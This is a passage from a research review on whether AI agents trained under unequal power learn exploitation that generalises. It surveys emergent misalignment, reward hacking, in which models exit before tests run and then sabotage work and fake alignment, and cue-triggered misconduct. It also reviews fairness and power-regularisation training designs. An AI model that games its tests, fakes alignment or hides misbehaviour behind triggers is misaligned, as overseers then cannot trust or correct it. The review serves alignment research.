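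Selfishness can spread between agents in the same way. When Hsing and colleagues trained a model on arguments for defecting and put it among unmodified Llama models, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. Both tendencies seem to spread through argument, since a cooperative agent that could only announce its vote influenced its teammates much less. The researchers reported no Sugarscape test of the defecting model, so their evidence that behaviour carries over to a new economy covers only cooperation.

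The game used for training may matter as much as the behaviour it rewards. In *Pedagogical Games*, researchers used moral rewards to train a model on purely numerical games, and its harmful actions then fell by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Training on reciprocity between pairs had no such effect. If the same is true of exploitation, a model that learns to take from one weaker partner may be less likely to exploit others in new settings than one that learns to take from a group.

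### Selfish and moral training on the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, comparing a selfish reward with moral ones. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff. One moral reward penalised defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another was the two players' combined payoff. They then tested the models on four other games with small payoff tables and found that some of the moral strategies carried over.

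They also trained a model on a selfish reward and then switched it to a moral one, and it unlearned the selfish strategy. This is some evidence against Ngo's worry that later training would only teach an agent to hide what it had learned earlier, but a model can drop a strategy in the game where it is retrained and still use it elsewhere. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the tests on other games were too much like the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the models had learned anything general.

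In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used games that differ more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another learned to base its choices on what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The second mover has power in this game because a first mover who has cooperated can do nothing if the other defects.

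The researchers then tried two other games. In the Trust Game, an investor hands over money that grows, and the other player either returns a share or keeps it all. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other refuses.

| Decision | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | A purely selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other has cooperated | 98% | 0% | 0% |
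| Returns a share to the investor | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split | 96% | 100% | Depends on what it expects |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 56% | 100% |

The selfish version learned to take every time in the training game. This behaviour partly transferred to another position of power, where the model kept the investor's money 45 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. But the model did not become consistently selfish. It kept the money less often when doing so earned it 90 points than when it earned 80, and it always refused a split that would have given it 15 points, although refusing left it with 10.

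The selfish version also behaved better than the original GPT-4o in one unrelated task. When two models set prices for competing firms, with instructions that subtly encouraged collusion, the original charged close to the monopoly price and the selfish version charged less. Cooperation between sellers hurts their customers, so an agent that cooperates less with its rival can do less harm to everyone else.

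### Narrow training that changes general conduct

Research outside game theory has found much broader effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general.

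Training on secure code, as a control, had no such effect. In the original tests, neither did a second control, which used the same insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Only the insecure examples without such a request suggested that the model was deceiving somebody. Betley's group proposed that this difference in apparent intention explains why only those examples changed the model's behavior in other settings.

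Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as imitation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded them for wrong answers, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The paper suggests that training may activate a representation of bad conduct that the model already has. A language model's training text includes many villains, and learning to act like one may be easier than learning to misbehave in only one task.

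The spread is uneven, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task as well while behaving better in general. So the effects of the same training could spread widely in one model and hardly at all in another, depending on what each had learned before.

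### Cheating on tests, and how trainers describe it

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, a kind of misconduct that can arise in ordinary training, in which a model earns a reward by fooling the check instead of doing the task. For example, a program can exit before the tests run, so that no test fails. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models in the study trained on synthetic documents and on coding environments that Anthropic actually uses. After learning to cheat, they cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to accept their trainers' aims.

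When the prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable, the same cheating led to 75 to 90 per cent less of the wider misalignment. This technique is called inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training on conversations. It removed the misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

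*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. The model was given 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hints about how to cheat. The paper's misalignment score averages ten measures, including one from a scenario in which a trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, but models trained on a version without loopholes did not, and neither did models that cheated after a prompt had told them it was acceptable.

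Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five.

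They propose that the documents could add an association but not remove an old one. They tested this by training the model on documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not have. After that model learned to cheat, it did judge actions more by their consequences. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one set of problems. More generally, a model's stated opinions can be a poor guide to how later training will change it. Asking an agent whether it believes in fair shares would not show what it had learned from a period of power.

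Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic study have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models of several sizes at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat, but became misaligned in only some runs and some tests. Prompts also did not help in the way they had in the Anthropic study. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked the model to cheat, though Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the rates were too low and variable to support much of a conclusion. Jose and Stastny found the effect without synthetic documents, so these can't be necessary, and the choice of model may matter more.

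### Misconduct that appears only on cue

A model can also look well behaved because the tests lack something present in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

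This resembles the conditional rule, except that the cue is fish rather than power. The model learned to misbehave when the cue appeared, and the harmless recipes taught it to behave well otherwise. Its only harmful training examples were poisoned recipes, but when cued it also gave harmful answers about how to make money and spend free time.

The pattern also appeared when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions. Even when nine-tenths of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the figure was 25 per cent when the prompt asked for answers laid out like a piece of code. With only a fifth of the examples insecure, that second figure was still 22.3 per cent, so diluting the bad examples hid the misalignment much more than it reduced it.

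Later training on good conduct worked better, but some misalignment remained. After 10,000 harmless examples, misaligned answers fell to about 0.4 per cent when questions used the code layout, which was still roughly ten times the rate without it. Describing bad conduct as acceptable during training also left a cue that could trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code described as being for teaching behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question included a similar note about preparing a class.

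The cues that trigger a learned behavior can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to adopt Hitler's persona when instructed to take on an unexpected character in role-play. Some of the models later adopted it even when instructed never to take on unexpected characters. They had apparently learned to respond to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

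This complicates the test with coins and computer time. An agent trained in a strong position may learn to respond to its advantage, or to something that accompanied it, such as a title or the layout of the prompt. In the second case, it might exploit an equal in a game that looks like the training game, and behave well in a strong position that looks different. To tell which it learned, researchers would have to vary power and appearance separately.

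### Would exploitation spread in the same way?

There are good reasons to think exploitation learned in training could carry over to other settings. Rewards alone can produce broad misalignment, and cheating on a test has led some models to harm people who had nothing to do with the test. Taking from a partner who can't refuse looks more like ordinary wrongdoing than exiting a program early to pass a test does. If misconduct spreads because a model already associates it with bad character, exploitation might spread further than reward hacking.

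But a model may not treat taking from others in a game as wrongdoing. Players are supposed to try to win, and the rules of a game may act like a prompt that permits cheating. Lu and colleagues taught the selfish version of GPT-4o to defect against every partner who cooperated, yet it still offered equal splits. Their worked solutions presented defection as the answer to a calculation, without suggesting malice. A model that learned to defect by threatening or deceiving its partner might have changed more.

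Power is also easier to detect than most of the conditions in these experiments, because an agent can usually tell whether its partner can refuse. The fish recipe results suggest that a reliable cue can confine misconduct almost entirely to situations where the cue is present. They also suggest that an agent might respond to the cue with worse behaviour than it practised in training, so a model that learned only to take coins when it was the stronger party might also deceive or threaten people when it has power over them.

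A language model that trains in both roles therefore seems most likely to learn a conditional rule, although the condition may depend partly on appearance. If it trains only as the strong side, a broader readiness to exploit is more plausible. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment doesn't apply to small networks trained from scratch, such as the agents that gather apples or play Chicken, because they weren't trained on text about villains. What they learn is more likely to stay tied to the game, as the ranks that Rachum and colleagues studied were tied to partners' numbers.

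### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained agents under unequal power and then tested them, with learning switched off, under equal power. The studies of insecure code and reward hacking change what a model learns to do but not the balance of power. In the Red-Black Game, both teams have the same options and payoffs.

Several experiments have done part of what is needed to test whether learned exploitation carries over to equals. Piche and colleagues trained a model to exploit an opponent that could not learn, but did not report how it then treated an equal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* varied the power structure without training any models in it, while El and Zou trained models in competition with equals. Weis and colleagues came closest, but their extortioners kept learning when they met equals, and those equals could push back in the same way. Pairing the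 extortioners with a patient, generous partner of equal power would have better tested whether they still took more than their share.

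## Training designs that change what unequal power teaches

Developers already train agents of unequal ability together, although nobody has yet measured the lasting effects of training under unequal power. A powerful agent learns to take from others only if taking earns it more. In Stag Hunt, for example, the language model that could steer its partner's learning taught the partner to cooperate, because cooperation was best for both. A developer can change what a strong agent gains, how much harm it can do, who can punish it, or how long it can expect to stay strong. Researchers have tested some of these designs, but others are only proposals.

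### A strong agent that needs directions

In Ngo's proposal for training obedient agents, a planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands and feedback, not the instructions. Even if the worker is much more capable than the planner, it has to listen because it can't tell what would earn the reward.

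Suppose the worker must fetch a parcel from one of four rooms, the planner tells it which one, and success gives both agents 1 point. A worker that picks a room at random averages 0.25 points. If the planner names the right room four times out of five, a worker that obeys averages 0.8. The worker would gain nothing by taking from the planner, since the two always earn the same.

Ngo would change the planner's goal during an episode, so that the worker has a reason to keep listening, and train each worker with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey only one. He would also use a very wide range of tasks, so that any other motive the worker might acquire, such as hoarding resources, is less rewarding than obedience in at least one of them. He doubted that a shared reward alone would be enough, because resources are also useful for helping others.

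Ngo proposed this without an experiment and said it was unclear whether it would work. The worker might learn to follow whoever knows more rather than to obey. If it could see the right room for itself, it would lose 0.2 points per task by obeying a planner that is wrong a fifth of the time. Ngo acknowledged that a worker that is more intelligent than its planner and sees more may sometimes do better to override it. He also worried that workers might learn to obey artificial planners but not people. Researchers could test what a worker had learned by showing it the instructions and having the planner order something else.

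### Lead agents and their sub-agents

The clearest public example of a trained agent team puts the learning on the other side. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trains a lead agent to divide a task, create sub-agents and give each a part of the work. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot freezes their weights. The lead agent's reward is

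λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures how well the team completed the whole task. The first term rewards the lead agent for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it may settle into doing everything itself. The second rewards it for subtasks that sub-agents finish, because otherwise it may create many of them for no purpose. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the result counts in the end.

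| | Ngo's proposal | Moonshot's method |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives directions | A weaker planner that sees the instructions | The lead agent |
| Who learns | Both | Only the lead agent |
| Reward for directing | The shared task reward | The task result, plus temporary bonuses |
| Reward for following | The shared task reward | None |
| Status | Untested | In use |

Moonshot also limits how many steps the team may take, counting the lead agent's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If three sub-agents need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the lead agent needs one, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the 30-step job equally among three sub-agents reduces this to 13, because the slowest sub-agent then needs 12. This gives the lead agent a reason to spread the work evenly, although the limit is meant to increase speed rather than fairness.

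The lead agent has almost all the power in this arrangement, but its sub-agents have no rewards for it to take. The behaviour Moonshot had to prevent, creating useless sub-agents, exploits the reward rule instead of a partner. This training therefore provides little evidence about whether a lead agent would exploit someone whose interests conflict with its own. That could soon matter, because Kimi K2.6 came with a preview of a feature for coordinating agents from different vendors, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). Kimi's *Agent Swarm* says Moonshot has kept the training method for its later K3 model, whose lead agent can direct up to 300 sub-agents.

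Other developers disclose less. Zhang found that OpenAI and Anthropic had described products in which agents work in parallel, but not whether they train agents to coordinate. Of the 84 works Zhang collected, 51 have an identified type of reward. Ten of these reward the team as a whole, four reward agents individually, and 15 combine several kinds. Zhang chose the works for a survey, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

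### Making agents less dependent on one another

Another approach is to reward agents for avoiding situations in which a partner could do them great harm. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a partner's power over an agent as the difference between two expected returns for that agent:

power = (return if the partner acts as usual) − (return if the partner makes the most harmful possible move now, then acts as usual)

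The agent then tries to maximise

task reward − λ × power

with power added up over every step, and λ setting how much task reward the agent will give up to be safer. In one of their games, an agent can earn 3 by a move that lets its partner wipe out the whole reward, or 2 by a safe move. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent should play safe if λ is above one-third. Li and Dennis prove that agents with this objective always have an equilibrium, and give two ways to train them:

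- Sample-based power regularisation (SBPR) occasionally replaces the partner's move with a harmful one, so that the agent learns from the damage.
- Power regularisation via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) calculates the possible damage at every step and subtracts it, multiplied by λ, from the agent's reward.

They tested both methods in a cooking game. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot nearby, and each has a private pot further away. They make eight soups if both use their private pots and can make nine if only one of them switches to the shared pot, but a wrong ingredient in the shared pot spoils a soup. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty.

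| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled soup | Ordinary | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Spoiled soup | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Spoiled soup | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion | Ordinary | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

Power can exceed the task reward because it adds up the possible loss at every step. PRIM lowered the reward by about a tenth in each version and removed almost all the danger in the second. SBPR failed on average in the second version, probably because harmful moves were too rare to learn from. With λ at 0.0001 and about 105 steps in an episode, the partner would make a harmful move in only about one episode in a hundred. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the large figures varied greatly between runs.

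These are measured results, but the two cooks always shared a reward, so neither had a reason to spoil the other's soup. The experiment shows how to protect a team from a faulty or hostile member, but not how to stop a strong agent from taking what it wants. The cooks became safer by using private pots, and a weak agent without such an outside option could not reduce its partner's power this way. PRIM also needs a simulator that can go back and try a different move, which is rarely possible outside training.

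The definition of power also doesn't count exploitation that has become routine. In the first Chicken table, if both agents usually yield, each has a power of 2 over the other, because it could start pressing and cut the other's payoff from 3 to 1. Once one agent always presses, its measured power is zero, because it can't reduce the other's payoff any further. A developer who relied on this measure alone would consider a despotic norm safer than mutual restraint.

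### Fairness rewards when agents are unequal

Developers can also penalise unequal results directly. In the method called inequity aversion, an agent's reward at each step becomes

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead of others)

where the comparisons use recent rewards. A second method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own departs from a target. The usual target is equality.

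Demir and colleagues tested both methods with unequal agents. In Harvest, an apple game with ten agents, half earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half earned 1.5, so the two groups' rewards would differ even if everyone picked the same number of apples. A low-reward agent can narrow the gap by removing a high-reward agent, even one that has picked its apples responsibly.

Under social value orientation, both groups used the beam about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play, so the low-reward agents must have been aiming at them in particular. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

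Demir and colleagues set α to 3 and β to 0.05 in Harvest, so the penalty for falling behind was 60 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount. Suppose a low-reward agent is 1 point behind the five high-reward agents and level with the other four. Its penalty is 3 × 5/9, or about 1.7 points, at every step. An apple is worth only 0.5 points, so the agent can hardly make up for the penalty by picking apples.

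Demir and colleagues made three corrections:

1. Before comparing agents, they placed each agent's recent reward within its own range, from the lowest it had reached in the episode to the highest.
2. They gave the fairness term more weight for agents whose actions had larger effects. In Harvest, its weight was 1.5 times as large for better-paid agents and for agents with a wider beam.
3. They let agents compare themselves with those they could see, and pass on older information about the rest, instead of giving every agent everyone's rewards.

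The results are reported as learning curves from ten runs per condition, not as a table of final scores. In Harvest with unequal pay, the corrected versions of inequity aversion removed the difference in how much time each group spent out of play. In an unequal version of the Coin Game, one agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, and an agent whose coin was taken lost twice what a coin was worth to it. Agents without a fairness reward took every coin they could and averaged about zero, because the losses cancelled the gains. Uncorrected inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and with the corrections both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

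In another version of Harvest, agents were rewarded equally for the same actions, but half had a wider beam and so more power. Uncorrected inequity aversion raised overall rewards but widened the gap between the two groups. The corrected version removed the gap, and agents attacked one another much less. This is the most direct evidence that a reward rule can offset a difference in the ability to harm others. But Demir and colleagues tested the three corrections together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

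The first correction can miss unfairness under a despotic norm because an agent's range depends on what it has earned in the episode, not on what it could have earned under a fairer arrangement. Suppose a dominant agent's recent reward has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 8, while the reward of an agent it keeps away from the apples has ranged from 0 to 1 and is now 0.8. Both agents score 0.8, so the rule detects no unfairness. The second correction requires the developer to know in advance which agents are powerful, and Demir and colleagues set its weights by hand.

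### Learning whom to punish

A developer can let agents learn a norm from what the group punishes instead of defining fairness in advance. In an experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, each agent had a classifier, a small network that learned from a public record of punishments to predict whether the group would disapprove of another agent's behavior. Agents punished each other by hitting them with a beam. An agent got a bonus for doing this when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large when its classifier predicted none.

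In one of the two games, agents plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted, or turns grey when it has been eating instead. Everyone gains if the group agrees on a colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant.

Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often than groups without it, and earned more even after subtracting the harm from punishment. They used the beam about as often, so the benefit must have come from whom they hit. In the second game, where agents have to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, groups with the classifier punished more often but still earned more. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than agents with the public record, but better than agents with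 no classifier.

The method strengthens whatever pattern appears early, good or bad. Some groups settled on blue because agents happened to plant it early and then punished those who didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop updating the classifier partway through training. When they kept updating it, earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because once a group had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and lost the ability to predict the group's disapproval.

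Agents also have to learn to enforce norms, and even pointless rules can help with this. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) adds a "silly rule", whose violation does no harm apart from the punishment it brings. The extra rule gave agents more practice at punishing violations, which made them better at enforcing the rules that mattered, and the population could benefit overall. The same practice would presumably also make agents better at enforcing an unfair rule.

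The effect of punishment therefore depends on who can punish. Every agent in the berry game had the same beam. The public record counts an agent as approving of another's behaviour if it could have hit that agent and didn't. An agent without a beam would never have that choice, so the record would contain neither its approval nor its disapproval. The classifiers would learn only what the armed agents punish, and the bonus would encourage those agents to punish the same behaviour. An agent with a longer beam would have more influence on the norm than its neighbours. These predictions follow from how the method works, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test unequal beams.

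Concentrating the power to punish in a few agents can still keep the peace, as it did among the pigtailed macaques, but it doesn't make outcomes fair. A developer who wants punishment to support an egalitarian norm therefore has to let weak agents punish strong ones, alone or as a group.

### Agents that expect to meet someone stronger

The last design leaves agents unequal but keeps them from assuming they will always be the strongest. ozb, an Effective Altruism Forum user, suggested training agents among others of widely varying intelligence, so that nearly all can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. The environment would reward reciprocity, make agents cooperate to get resources, and let weaker agents defeat a stronger one by joining forces. Agents would then learn to respect the less intelligent because they want the more intelligent to respect them. The proposal is short and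 untested, and ozb said it was not fully thought through.

The first difficulty is that an agent that will later be weak benefits from restraint now only if stronger agents will know how it treated weaker ones and respond accordingly. In Chicken, when a weak agent yields, a strong one gets 4 by pressing and 3 by yielding too. If stronger agents will later treat it the same way whatever it does, it should take the 4. If they will yield to it only when it has shown restraint, it gives up 1 point with each weaker partner but gains 2 with each stronger one, getting 3 instead of 1.

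Even so, the incentive for restraint can disappear, starting with the strongest agent. Suppose ten agents have fixed, known ranks, and each meets every other once. The strongest never meets anyone stronger, so it gains nothing from restraint and always presses its advantage. The second strongest has only one stronger partner, which will press its advantage anyway, so it has no reason for restraint either. The same reasoning applies to each lower rank, so every agent presses its advantage against everyone below it.

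An agent that had no idea of its rank would expect to meet 4.5 weaker agents and 4.5 stronger ones. If the others also reward restraint, it would lose 4.5 points by holding back and gain 9. But it would learn its rank as it met more partners, so the developer would have to keep changing the ranks or hiding them. Weis and colleagues' experiments with mixed pools of partners provide related evidence. Their agents cooperated when they had to work out whom they were playing, and learned to defect when they were given that information. However, those agents differed in how they learned, not in strength.

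Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, offer a formal argument that intelligent players should take turns instead of forming a fixed ranking. Each player chooses a chair at the same time as the others, and wins the round if nobody else has chosen it. There are more players than chairs, and the game continues indefinitely. With five players and four chairs, at most three can win a round. The paper compares two norms:

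- Under the caste norm, the three highest-ranked players each have a chair to themselves. The other two both choose the fourth chair and always lose.
- Under the turn-taking norm, players keep track of who has won at whose expense, and those who have won least get the free chairs. Each player wins three-fifths of the time in the long run.

Santos-Lang and Homan conclude that if players switch norms whenever this improves their long-run results, all of them will end up taking turns or getting equal results some other way. Their proof starts with the lowest-ranked player under the caste norm, who would do better if everyone took turns. But they also argue that a player who abandons the caste norm alone gains nothing, so they assume that the other players who aren't yet taking turns will switch if the lowest-ranked one does. The top three players have no obvious reason to switch, since their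 share of wins would fall from 100 to 60 per cent.

The two low-ranked players can give the top player a reason to accept turn-taking. Either of them can choose the top player's chair without being worse off, since it would have lost anyway. The top player then loses too, and the other low-ranked player wins because it has the fourth chair to itself. If the two low-ranked players alternate in doing this, each wins half the time and the top player never wins, so the top player would be better off if everyone took turns.

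This threat works because every player can spoil any other's round. The players have different records but the same moves, so their power is equal. If the top player could lock its chair, the others could no longer threaten it, and it could keep winning. Santos-Lang and Homan reply that no fortification is likely to prevent retaliation forever. But an agent that could tell it was now stronger than all the others together would have little reason to worry about retaliation later.

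The proof also considers only two norms. The paper describes a third, in which some players take turns among themselves and exclude someone else. With three players and two chairs, two players who exclude the other can each win half the time instead of a third of the time. Santos-Lang and Homan argue that the excluded player can retaliate and break up the coalition, but they don't include the coalition strategy in the theorem. They also asked five language models, all now outdated, to recommend moves for five players and four buttons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended a caste system, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recommended a rotation. These were informal tests of the advice models give, not of agents trained in changing positions.

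An experiment on changing positions would have to test whether an agent still shows restraint once it has no reason to expect a stronger rival. Researchers could train agents whose ranks keep changing, then give one of them reliable evidence that it is now the strongest and will remain so. If it starts taking from the others, it had learned to hold back only while a stronger agent might appear. If it continues to hold back when no other agent can punish it, training has given it a disposition toward restraint.
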